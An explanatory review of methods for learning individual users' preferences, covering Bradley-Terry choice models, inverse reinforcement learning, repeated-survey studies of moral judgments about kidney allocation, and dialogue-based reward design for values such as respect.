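# Personalising automated decisions to individual users whose preferences are abstract and changing

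## How a machine infers one person's preferences

Personalising automated decisions means fitting a machine's choices to the person it serves. A powered prosthetic ankle can push off harder for one wearer than for another, a car can brake earlier, and a text assistant can write shorter replies. The machine needs a description of the person's preferences, which the person often cannot give. Methods for inferring those preferences come mainly from economics, robotics and machine learning.

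A passenger who asks an automated car for a "comfortable" ride hasn't specified the acceleration, braking, route or distance from the vehicle in front, all of which the car controls. A passenger who gets carsick may mean gentle bends, while a nervous one may mean a long gap to the lorry ahead. The car also has to work out how much extra journey time the passenger would accept for a smoother trip, because the smoothest option, if journey time didn't matter, would be not to move at all.

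### From a request to a score

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another in a given situation and at a given time. Someone who wants a fast drive on Monday morning and a gentle one on Sunday, with a child asleep in the back, is therefore not contradicting herself. A *feature* is a measurable property of an option, such as travel time or braking force. A *reward function* assigns each action or outcome a number for how much the person wants it. A reward function learned from data about people's choices or ratings is called a *reward model*. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its action in each situation. People also have policies, in the sense of regular ways of acting.

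The commonest reward function is a weighted sum:

U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + wn·un

Each u is the value of one feature, and each w is the weight this person gives it. Suppose the car scores rides from 0 to 1 on shortness and smoothness. A fast ride gets 0.9 for shortness and 0.4 for smoothness, and a gentle ride gets 0.5 and 1.0. If a passenger gives shortness a weight of 2 and smoothness a weight of 3, the fast ride totals 3.0 and the gentle ride 4.0.

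Nobody chooses as regularly as that sum would imply, so most methods turn the difference between two scores into a probability. The usual way is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

Equal scores would give each ride a 50% chance of being chosen. The gap of 1 between the two rides gives 73%, so this passenger should take the gentle ride roughly three times in four. If her weight on shortness rises from 2 to 4, the scores become 4.8 and 5.0. The gap shrinks to 0.2 and the probability to 55%, which a handful of rides can't distinguish from 50%.

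*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two explanations for the randomness in a passenger's choices, both of which lead to the same formula. Economists usually assume that she always takes the ride that is best for her, but that an observer cannot see everything that affects which ride is best, such as a headache. Much of machine learning instead treats the choosing itself as random. The difference has practical consequences because a headache that makes smooth braking matter more is part of what she prefers that day, whereas a slip of the finger is *noise*, variation in her answers that reflects no change in what she prefers. A car that cannot detect headaches will treat both the same way.

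### What counts as evidence

Choices between two rides are one of several kinds of evidence about a person's preferences. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a designer can treat nearly all these kinds of evidence as noisy choices from a set of options, even when nobody presented the options. For instance, a designer can treat switching a robot off as choosing "off" over "let it carry on".

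| Evidence | What the passenger does | What the method assumes about her |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Drives the route herself | Slips aside, she drove better by her own lights than in any other way open to her |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks one of two rides | She can tell the rides apart and answers by their scores |
| Correction | Touches the brake, or pushes a robot's arm aside | She chose that adjustment over every other she could have made |
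| Rating | Marks a ride good or bad | She applies the same standard each time |
| Stated wish | Says "no sudden braking" | Her words pick out the rides she would accept |

These assumptions fail in different ways. Demonstrations need skill, and Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that few people can steer a many-jointed robot arm well by remote control. He also cites work suggesting that people want an automated car to drive more timidly than they do themselves. The meaning of a correction depends on which options the person considered, and nobody records those. A driver who brakes because she didn't notice the empty lane beside her has not rejected that lane. For ratings, Jeon and colleagues' version of reward and punishment takes approval to mean that the machine did better than the person expected, so a passenger could praise a ride in the first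 week and not in the tenth because her expectations had risen, even if the ride and her taste stayed the same.

Answering a comparison takes no skill, but one answer carries little information. Suppose the car considers its passenger equally likely to be either of the two described above, one of whom picks the gentle ride 73% of the time and the other 55%. If she picks it once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she fits the first description to 57%. Five such picks in a row raise it to 81%, and a real system has to distinguish among a continuum of weights rather than two candidates. Bıyık therefore begins with a demonstration, which roughly narrows the range, and then asks comparisons that the system selects because they are expected to be informative. In his user study, people rated a robot trained this way as better at its task than one trained on demonstrations alone, though he found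 no evidence that they thought the method easier to use.

A mild preference expressed carefully and a strong one expressed carelessly can also produce the same record of choices. Jeon and colleagues multiply the scores by a "rationality coefficient", which is high for a careful chooser and low for an erratic one. With a coefficient of 5, a score gap of 0.2 yields the same 73% as a gap of 1 did before.

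### Wants and mistakes

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible. A typical inverse method guesses the weights in a person's reward function and computes how someone with those weights would act at each point, counting later consequences as well as immediate ones. It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

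The method can work at large scale. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, whose recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But one person makes far fewer trips than that, and Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, observe that data on one user in one context "will always be sparse".

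More data of the same kind would not fully determine the person's reward function. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, a reward function contains 30 numbers. The person's choice probabilities supply only 20, two free values per situation, because choices reveal differences in value but never the level. The other ten must be assumed, and Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption can fit past behaviour perfectly but predict badly when the environment changes. They cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can supply the missing information.

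That repair assumes that the person acts well by her own reward function, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption, which makes the problem much worse. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour. If a passenger always takes the fast ride, she may want speed and choose well, want gentleness and always choose badly, or want nothing in particular and press the left-hand button out of habit. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could be one that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

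Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices does not help identify her preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula illustrates their main point. Reversing the sign of every weight makes the passenger hate what she seemed to like, and reversing the sign of the rationality coefficient makes her tend to pick the worse ride by her own standard. The two minus signs cancel, so every predicted probability stays the same. In a computer program, the double reversal adds only a few symbols, so the description of her opposite is about as short as the description of her. They also make the stronger claim that the sensible description is longer than absurd ones such as "she wants exactly whatever she does". That claim is a conjecture based on how intricate human biases are, and the sign reversal does not depend on it. All of their results about simplicity depend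 on what one accepts as a reasonable programming language.

One example is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which is the right choice if she wants the money and goes by the odds. It is also the right choice if she wants Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and takes his confidence as a sign of strong cards.

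A person could probably resolve this ambiguity by spending a few more evenings with Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this because they already share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these "normative assumptions" and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. Machines can use such assumptions too. Every method that fixes the rationality coefficient as positive assumes that people choose what they prefer more often than not, which rules out the mirror-image passenger.

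Systematic errors can still mislead a method that assumes people's mistakes are random. If a passenger chooses the fast ride because she always underestimates how ill it will make her, the method will infer that she enjoys speed. Some methods model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the earlier bias-aware work it reviews treats the person's policy as fixed over time, so that work does not cover a passenger who is still learning how the fast ride affects her.

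Asking the user to compare options narrows down her possible preferences further. In Jeon and colleagues' geometric account, each error-free answer divides the space of possible preference weights in two and rules out one side. The answers must still reflect her actual preferences, though. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs and simulations to study a harsher kind of probe than questions. Its simulated user tries options, perceives the outcomes through a distorting filter and learns from what she perceives. Suppose a service works half the time, and she mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. She will behave exactly like someone who perceives outcomes accurately and uses a service that works 70% of the time, and no record of her actions, however long, can distinguish the two.

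If a user filters outcomes through confirmation bias, discounting failures more heavily the surer she already is, a deliberate run of bad outcomes can expose the bias, because she will carry on when a clear-sighted user would give up. The test can fail if her filter doesn't depend on her beliefs. It is also clearly risky when the bad outcomes are hard stops in traffic.

### When the preference itself will not hold still

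Even if the assumptions about error are sound, the machine can still fail to infer the preference, because the preference is abstract and changes, the person may not know it, and the system may change it.

The score can reflect an abstract preference only through features the designers chose to measure. If they recorded braking force and travel time but not sway, no set of weights can express a dislike of sway. The passenger's choices will still reflect that dislike, but the model will treat them as noise.

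A user may also have no ranking to report. Psychologists use the term *preference construction* for forming a preference while choosing, rather than consulting one already settled. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. They also cite survey research in which the order of the questions altered people's assessments of their own values. They treat the first result as a bias, in which an irrelevant number distorts the true price a person has in mind. If preferences are constructed, people had no true price until they were asked, and the number helped form the one they gave. The experiment as they describe it fits either explanation. Preference construction is the harder problem for a machine, because its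 first question may help form the preference that its later questions measure.

Settled preferences can also undergo *preference drift*, a lasting change in what a person prefers, as when a new parent stops caring about arriving early. The machine may cause the change. Murray-Smith and colleagues model user and computer as each other's environment, each adapting to the other. Armstrong and Mindermann give a more direct example, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, they buy the product, and the system infers that they really like it. *Influence*, in the strict sense, is a change in a person's preferences that would not have happened without the system.

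### Thirty fast rides in fifty

A changing preference and a steady but noisy one can produce the same total number of choices. Suppose a car offers a passenger the same two rides on each of fifty trips, and she takes the fast one 30 times. That is the expected number if she has a steady 60% preference for the fast ride, but also if her preference starts at 90% and drops to 30% halfway through (22.5 + 7.5 = 30). On trip fifty-one, the car should choose the fast ride if her preference is steady and the other ride if it has changed. In a Bradley–Terry model, a steady preference means the fast ride scores about 0.4 higher than the other ride throughout, while a changing one means it starts 2.2 higher and ends 0.85 lower.

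The standard calculation cannot distinguish a changing preference from noise in the answers. Bıyık's formula, like most, multiplies the probabilities of the individual answers, assuming that each depends only on the question and on one fixed set of weights. The order of the answers to a repeated question therefore does not affect the result. Bıyık notes that a preference that switches between two states "shows up as noise" when the method fits a single reward function. His alternative fits two sets of weights and a rule for moving between them, although in his driving study the two sets did not differ significantly for individual users.

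The order of the answers shows whether a preference has changed far better than their total does. If 23 of the fast rides fall in the first half of the record and 7 in the second, the record is about 130,000 times more probable under a drop from 90% to 30% than under a steady 60%. If the split is 15 and 15, the evidence favours a steady 60% by an even larger factor. Real records are seldom this clear. A split of 17 and 13 could easily arise by chance under a steady 60%, but it is also the expected result of a mild decline from 68% to 52%. A program that can look for a turning point anywhere in the record will often find one in pure noise.

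Asking a passenger the same question twice within a few minutes, before her tastes can change, measures the noise in her answers directly. If her answers are independent, a passenger whose chance of choosing one option stays at 60% will contradict herself on 48% of such pairs. A passenger whose chance drifts from 90% to 30% will contradict herself on 18% of pairs at the start and 42% at the end. If one answer comes from the start and the other from the end, she will contradict herself 66% of the time, and the excess over both earlier rates indicates drift. These calculations fail if she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, which makes her look surer than she is.

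Neither the order nor the repeats explain the change. She may have come to dislike speed. The second half of the rides may have taken place in winter, on icy roads, in which case her ranking for any given road surface never changed. She may have had no settled view until she had taken twenty-five rides. Or the car may have driven its fast rides so roughly that it put her off them. Establishing that would require knowing what she would have chosen after twenty-five rides in a different car.

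## Kidney allocation: how often the same person gives a different answer

More patients need a kidney than there are kidneys available, and some researchers want to build people's moral judgments into the software that helps allocate the kidneys. They usually survey each person once to learn those judgments. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) instead asked the same people the same questions up to ten times over several days.

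Each question showed two hypothetical patients and asked which should get the only kidney. Eight features described each patient: dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, expected working hours afterwards, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of organ rejection. A session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The study planned five sessions, which took place about two days apart on average.

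Each session included the same six scenarios, twice each, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In one of the easiest, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B 10, and the other seven features all favoured B. In one of the hardest, the first patient had two children, nine years of waiting and no criminal record. The second had four children, seven years of waiting and two violent crimes on record, and would gain five more years of life than the first. The remaining four features were split evenly between them.

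### How often the answers changed

*Response stability* is the share of times a person chooses her most frequent pick when shown the same scenario repeatedly. If she sees a scenario ten times and chooses patient A eight times, her response stability is 0.8, and she has given a different answer 20% of the time. The minimum is 0.5, but someone choosing by coin toss would average higher than that over a small number of showings, about 0.62 over ten and 0.66 over six.

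On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often where the trade-offs were harder. Choosing at random would give 50%. Two answers from the same person will differ more often than this, because either one can be the unusual answer. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will contradict herself on 32% of pairs of occasions, which matters to a designer who asks once and relies on the answer later. People may also be inconsistent on questions that aren't moral. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of replies from a text assistant twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one reply only slightly better, the rate was 59%.

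Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the kidney figures cover only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 finished all five. If those who dropped out were less careful or less interested, the true rate of change among the public is higher. Keswani and colleagues also discarded answers with extreme response times, which probably lowers the measured rate a little more, since people who took longer gave somewhat less stable answers.

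*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported much the same result from two smaller studies, with up to ten sessions in two weeks. The first analysed answers from 19 people and the second from 52. In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in three scenarios on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time in three on which people disagreed. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated scenario.

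Accidental selections explain little of this inconsistency. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste doesn't explain it either, at least in the divisive scenarios, where answers that departed from a person's usual choice took between 1.4 and 4.6 seconds longer on average. The number of differences between the patients seems to matter less than whether those differences conflict. One pair differed on all five features and still got the same answer 99% of the time.

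### Are hard choices less stable because of noise?

Keswani and colleagues found that a person's answers were less stable when the person found the scenario difficult, used many features or took a long time. They conclude that the changes are more than "random noise", because the changes are correlated with how the person was thinking.

Ordinary noise would also produce the link with difficulty, so the link does not support that conclusion. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person whose weights never change will depart from her usual answer 6% of the time if the patients' scores differ by 2.75, and 20% of the time if they differ by 1.4. Fixed weights and steady noise would therefore reproduce the whole range.

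Their measure of difficulty, the gap between the two patients' scores, has another weakness. The scores use weights that a program fitted to the person's other answers. If someone answers erratically, the program gives her small weights, so all her scenarios look like close calls. Boerstler and colleagues removed this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found that people answered more consistently when the gap was wider. So closeness does seem to matter, but a close call can lead someone to change her answer even if her priorities are fixed. She may even be indifferent between the two patients, and could then choose differently on different days without being inconsistent. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility and add that the result would still matter to the patients.

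The two showings within each session offer a better test because contradictory answers to them measure noise. If people contradicted themselves more often between sessions than within them, the excess would point to preference drift. Response stability combines both kinds of repeat, but Keswani and colleagues have put their data online, so someone could still separate the two.

### Comparing the rules behind the answers

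The second measure, *model stability*, concerns the rule that a person seems to be following. A program fits one model to her 60 answers from one session and another to her 60 answers from a different session, and both models then predict her choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Suppose the predictions match for 80% of the pairs. If each model picks patient A half the time, they would match for 50% by chance, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

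(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

Identical predictions score 1, and chance agreement scores 0.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). A low stability score does not necessarily mean that the person changed. Sixty answers give only rough estimates of eight weights, so two models of the same person will differ even if the person has not changed.

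Boerstler and colleagues measured how much models fitted to separate sessions would differ even if the person's preferences never changed. They simulated a chooser that always followed the same list of rules, such as "longest wait first, then most elderly dependents", and gave it the scenarios that each participant had seen. Models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on only about 88% of all possible comparisons, compared with about 80% for a real person's sessions and about 74% for models of two different people. The unchanging chooser's models therefore disagreed on about 12% of comparisons, which is more than half the 20% found for real people.

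The studies take the remaining gap, between 88% and 80%, as evidence that people change their rules from one session to the next. But the artificial chooser made no errors, so a person with fixed weights and some noise would also fall below 88%. The studies don't show how far. A fairer control would be an artificial chooser with fixed weights that contradicts itself as often as the participant did.

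Keswani and colleagues' paper includes neither control. The correlation with elapsed time is better evidence of real change, since errors in fitting a model would not be expected to grow over a few days. But the correlation is small, and a person's longest gap always starts at her first session, when the task was new to her.

### Four groups of people

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 people into four groups at the median of each measure. To describe how each group changed, they estimated how much each feature contributed to a person's choices in each session, and how evenly those contributions were spread.

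| Answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They started with few features and leaned more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They simplified in the same way, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features, and the weights moved a good deal between sessions |

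The paper proposes that people in the two groups with stable answers rely increasingly on one factor, those in the third group judge in a steady but complex way, and those in the last group change how much weight they give each factor.

Splitting people at the median labels about half of them "unstable", however steady they all are. The split is based on a model-stability total, which by the printed formula adds one score for each pair of consecutive sessions, so someone who came three times has two scores and someone who came five times has four. Unless the totals were adjusted for this, someone could look unstable just because they left early.

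The reweighting mechanism has the weakest support. In the last group, the measured shift in weights rose steeply with session number (a correlation of 0.74), but that measure is a running total of squared changes and can only go up, so it would also rise for a person with fixed weights and noisy answers. That person's fitted weights would also vary more than other people's, which is how the last group differs from the rest. Members of the last group answered faster than those in the third group, which is consistent with carelessness. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have just answered more randomly.

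### What instability does to prediction

For each person, Keswani and colleagues trained two small neural networks on 80% of her answers and tested them on the rest. One network gave each patient a score and compared the scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. Some of that error is unavoidable. If a person gives her usual answer to a question only 80% of the time, a model given only the question can't have an expected accuracy above 80% on that question.

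They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The gap between the same two groups shrank to 0.05, but the error was higher in all four groups than with the personal networks. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) likewise found that models of individuals predicted kidney judgments gathered over two weeks better than models of groups did, so each person's answers follow a pattern of their own even though they vary.

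Prediction also got worse with time. Keswani and colleagues trained the scoring network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, the error increased significantly with the number of questions since training when they trained on the first, third or fourth session. The increase was not quite significant when they trained on the second.

Most of the difference in error between the least and most stable groups was there from the start. If the regression used natural logarithms, the network trained on the first session started with an error of roughly 24% for the least stable group and 14% for the most stable. Over the next 240 questions, the error grew by about 7 and 3 percentage points respectively. This is what one would expect if the least stable people were mainly noisy and drifted only a little. However, the test questions began about two days after training,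 so a quick change of mind would also count towards the starting difference.

The study had little chance of detecting slower changes. The sessions could be spread over two weeks, but people who completed all five took a little over eight days on average, and the third session ended less than four days after the first began.

### Fatigue or a settled view

The participants with stable answers simplified their rules as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most. Or they may have started without a clear view and worked one out, in which case the simpler rule is their considered judgment. A designer should give recent choices more weight if the second explanation is right, but trust the early answers if the first is.

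Both explanations are plausible. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's condition during a task systematically distort the preferences she reports. For the other explanation, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on psychological research in which choosing changed people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Many of the participants probably had such preferences, because they were lay people with no patient in front of them and most had little reason to have thought about kidney allocation before. Transplant doctors might have arrived with a settled rule. If making 300 comparisons gave the lay participants such a rule, the study helped to form the preferences it was measuring.

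The timing of the simplification might help distinguish tiredness from a settled view. Tiredness should build up over the 60 comparisons in a session and mostly lift before the next session two days later, while a settled view should still be there at that session's first question. The test isn't perfect, because boredom with the study as a whole could also last from one session to the next.

Keswani and colleagues asked the people who finished all five sessions to rate, at the end, how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted models in the two groups with stable answers, where people relied on few features but said that more of them mattered. Someone who had deliberately settled on a simple rule should be able to report it, so this is slight evidence that the stable groups were using a shortcut. However, the difference between groups was only borderline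 significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

A third explanation is that participants changed how they chose when torn between two options, without tiring or changing their priorities. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people with fixed priorities who were sometimes torn but had to pick an option. When the simulated people settled such cases by the feature that mattered most to them, the fitted model gave that feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. If real participants settled more of these cases this way as the sessions went on, their rules would appear to simplify. In the simulation, the error reduced the value obtained by about 1% of what was available in an average decision and 17% in the worst one.

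Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say they are torn or indifferent, and asking them directly about their priorities. In their simulations, reports of indecision also let the program learn the weights from fewer questions.

Consistency tests help with noise but have trouble recognising a legitimate change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings of the kind companies use to train chatbots. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Among 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, the researchers judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, and just one a genuine but unsettled view. These labels rest largely on the researchers' reading of the content, such as whether a greeting gives anyone a reason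 to prefer one score to another.

They propose checking whether answers are consistent over time, under different wordings, in a different order and across related questions. A participant who has reconsidered how much a criminal record should count would fail the first check, as would someone with no view. She would pass the others if her new answers were consistent with one another, but so would a tired participant who had started to look only at the years of life gained.

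To distinguish those two, someone has to ask people why they chose as they did, and Keswani and colleagues call for data on those reasons. The closest work is an interview study by several of the same researchers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) had people talk through three kidney comparisons taken from Boerstler and colleagues. Flanigan and Si cite earlier experiments in which people choosing between kidney patients often said they were undecided when the survey let them. Some of the changed answers in the repeated surveys may therefore have come from people who were torn all along. Showing that a particular person had changed her mind would take at least two interviews, one before her answers changed and one after.

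## Respectful behaviour: turning a personal value into a score

A request for "respectful" behaviour, like one for a "comfortable" ride, doesn't name any features a machine can detect. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents a chat system that asks people for their reasons and uses those reasons to judge new behaviour.

The first test used a simple game. A six-by-six grid is divided into four orchards, each scattered with apples and garbage and owned by one of four simulated characters. The user watches a blue character, which earns points for apples but not for garbage, and says whether it treats its neighbours respectfully.

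### From a conversation to a verdict

The program sorts more than 1,000 recorded runs of the game into groups of similar runs. It shows the user the most typical run from each group, so that a handful of clips covers a range of behaviour. For each clip, the user says whether the character acted respectfully and explains why in one to three sentences.

A language model then takes the explanations and a text version of each run as input. It predicts which features the user is relying on and suggests others. If she has objected to trespassing, it might list staying in one's own orchard as a feature that seems to matter to her, and suggest picking up garbage and stealing apples as others that could count. She says whether the prediction is right and whether the suggested features matter. If her view has changed, she can go back and explain the clips again.

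Next, the program searches a second pool for runs it can't yet judge. For each run, the language model assigns probabilities to "respectful" and "disrespectful", and the gap between them is its confidence. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a confidence of 0.98, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.10. The user explains the run with the smallest gap, and the program repeats the step until every gap is wide enough. To save time, the studies limited each user to one pass through this step and one return to the earlier clips.

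The finished reward model is a language model whose prompt contains a description of the game, the conversation with the user and the run to be judged. It outputs 1 if the run fits the user's idea of respect and 0 if it doesn't. The program never calculates weights for the features. Because the model reads the whole run, it can apply rules about the order of events, such as clearing garbage before eating apples. But a yes or no can't express degrees. If a user forbids trespassing, one step into a neighbour's orchard and ten steps both score 0, though she would probably mind ten steps more.

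### Two people who both ask for respect

Suppose Ana and Ben both ask for a respectful character and watch the same two runs. In the first, the character stays in its own orchard, eats its apples and leaves the garbage alone. In the second, it enters a neighbour's orchard, picks up three pieces of garbage, takes no apples and goes home.

| | Stays in its own orchard | Garbage picked up | Ana's score | Ben's score |
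|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second run | No | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Ana told the system that respect means keeping out of other people's orchards, while Ben told it that respect means cleaning up, whoever owns the land. They therefore rank the two runs in opposite orders. A model that averaged their scores would give each run 0.5, so the scores would not favour either run.

Real participants differed at least as much. Blair and colleagues recruited 21 people at the University of Waterloo for the respect study and found 12 features in their explanations. One participant considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and three others used seven features each. Only two participants used the same set of features.

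### How well the scores matched people's judgments

After the conversation, each participant labelled the same 50 runs as respectful or not. The researchers used 30 of the labels to train small neural networks for comparison and kept the other 20 to test every method.

They then repeated the procedure with nine people and a different task. Participants said what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of imaginary accidents in which the car must stay on course or swerve, harming different people or animals in each case.

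| Method | What it learned from | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue system | 4 explained examples (6 for the car) and the conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | The user's explanations of examples | 59% | 53% |
| Personal network | 30 of the user's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Pooled network | 30 labels from every user | 48% | 77% |

The respect figures are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on respectful runs and the accuracy on disrespectful ones. A program that labelled every run respectful would score 50%.

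In the respect study, the dialogue system beat the version without reflection by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 13). Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps. But the dialogue also gave the language model more information, including the user's own verdict on which features mattered, and this could explain the gain even if the conversation clarified nothing for the user. How much more information the model received is unclear. In the 2024 account, the comparison version received only the explanations that users gave before reflecting. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a revised account of the same studies, implies that it also received the examples chosen for uncertainty.

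In the car study, the personal network did much better than the dialogue system. According to a figure caption in the 2024 paper, the dialogue system beat every alternative in that study, but the paper's accuracy figures contradict this. The dialogue needed fewer examples but took longer. Participants spent about 18 minutes on the car dialogue and 12 minutes labelling 50 dilemmas, so the 30 labels the network used to reach 79% accuracy took roughly seven minutes. They labelled after the dialogue, though, so practice may have made them faster.

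Blair and colleagues take the pooled network's failure in the respect study as evidence that people define respect differently, because it did no better than chance even with 630 labels. However, everyone labelled the same runs, so the labels covered at most 50 distinct runs. Participants also agreed with one another more often than chance (a kappa of 0.336, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a network that had learned the majority view should have scored above 50%. The network probably failed partly because it was trained on too few runs. The participants' explanations are better evidence that their definitions differed.

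### Choosing the features

In the car study, accuracy also depended on how the designer described the options. The personal networks that reached 79% received each dilemma as 26 numbers, such as the difference in how many people each choice would harm. When the researchers gave other personal networks pictures of the same dilemmas, accuracy fell to 67%. The participants' judgments were the same in both cases, but the second set of networks had to learn from only 30 examples that the number of victims mattered.

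In the dialogue system, by contrast, users can name features that no designer listed. Some participants excused trespassing if the neighbour had trespassed first, a rule few designers would have thought to include. But the system can't use a feature missing from its records. The text version of a run records mostly the positions of characters, apples and garbage.

### What a value means and how much it weighs

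Ana and Ben disagree about what respect is. Two people can also agree on what a value means but disagree about how much it matters. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) treat meaning and importance as separate learning tasks. The first is to learn a function that scores any behaviour on one value alone, and the second is to learn the weight each person gives to each value.

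In one example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. She therefore takes the motorway, although efficiency matters more to her and the city route is more efficient. She would choose the city route only if she gave efficiency more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability.

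Adding the scores in this way works only if the system has correctly learned the size of each difference as well as the order. If it learned that the motorway is more sustainable but put the difference at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the motorway's advantage in sustainability would no longer outweigh the city's weighted advantage of 0.6 in efficiency, and the system would send the driver through the city. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore train on comparisons that include how much better one option is on a given value. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best reproduce a person's behaviour.

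The method was tested on simulated decision-makers in two settings. In one, simulated firefighters balanced professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against "proximity", meaning saving lives whatever the danger. From 10,000 comparisons per value, the program learned to score each value well enough to rank about 99% of test pairs correctly. It then estimated how much weight the firefighters gave each value, to within about 0.002. Estimating the weights was easier than it would be with people, because the program had each firefighter's complete policy instead of a sample of choices.

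The other setting was a map based on part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned all three meanings almost perfectly, but the researchers had defined them as fuel use, a discomfort score and travel time, which were exactly the inputs it was given. It only had to work out which input went with which value, whereas most of the difficulty in scoring respectful behaviour is finding the inputs.

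The weights were harder to recover on the road map. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. With those estimates, it reproduced the driver's routes exactly and ranked 95% of random pairs of routes correctly. The program could not separate sustainability from efficiency because roads that saved time also tended to save fuel. In a city where cars burned more fuel on the fast roads, the program could recommend the wrong route with these weights.

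### When the meaning is not shared

Both tasks become harder when a system has to learn from many people at once. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn one shared meaning for each value and group people who give the values similar weights. Each simulated person compares pairs of behaviours on every value separately and then overall.

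With 15 simulated firefighters, the method correctly predicted 96.8% of overall preferences in comparisons held back for testing, compared with 92.2% for an adapted version of an existing method. With 28 simulated drivers, who weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort, the scores were 90.8% and 89.0%. The method learned the meaning of comfort less well, matching the drivers' judgments in only 75% of comparisons. The drivers had 14 different sets of weights, which the method reduced to four to six groups.

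Real people would find it a burden to answer so many questions. Each simulated firefighter gave 300 judgments for the initial training, and each driver gave 400, before the program asked any further questions as it learned.

Both papers assume that people roughly agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend this for fields such as medicine, where professionals share an understanding of terms like autonomy, but accept that the assumption may fail in a multicultural society. The orchard study suggests that it can fail even among students and staff at one university. Suppose a system learned from most users that respect means staying in one's own orchard, and treated tidiness as a separate value. When Ben preferred the run in which the character collected garbage, the system would infer that he cared little about respect and a lot about tidiness. It might predict his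 choices well for a long time, but if he asked for more respect, it would keep the character in its own orchard and leave the garbage uncollected.

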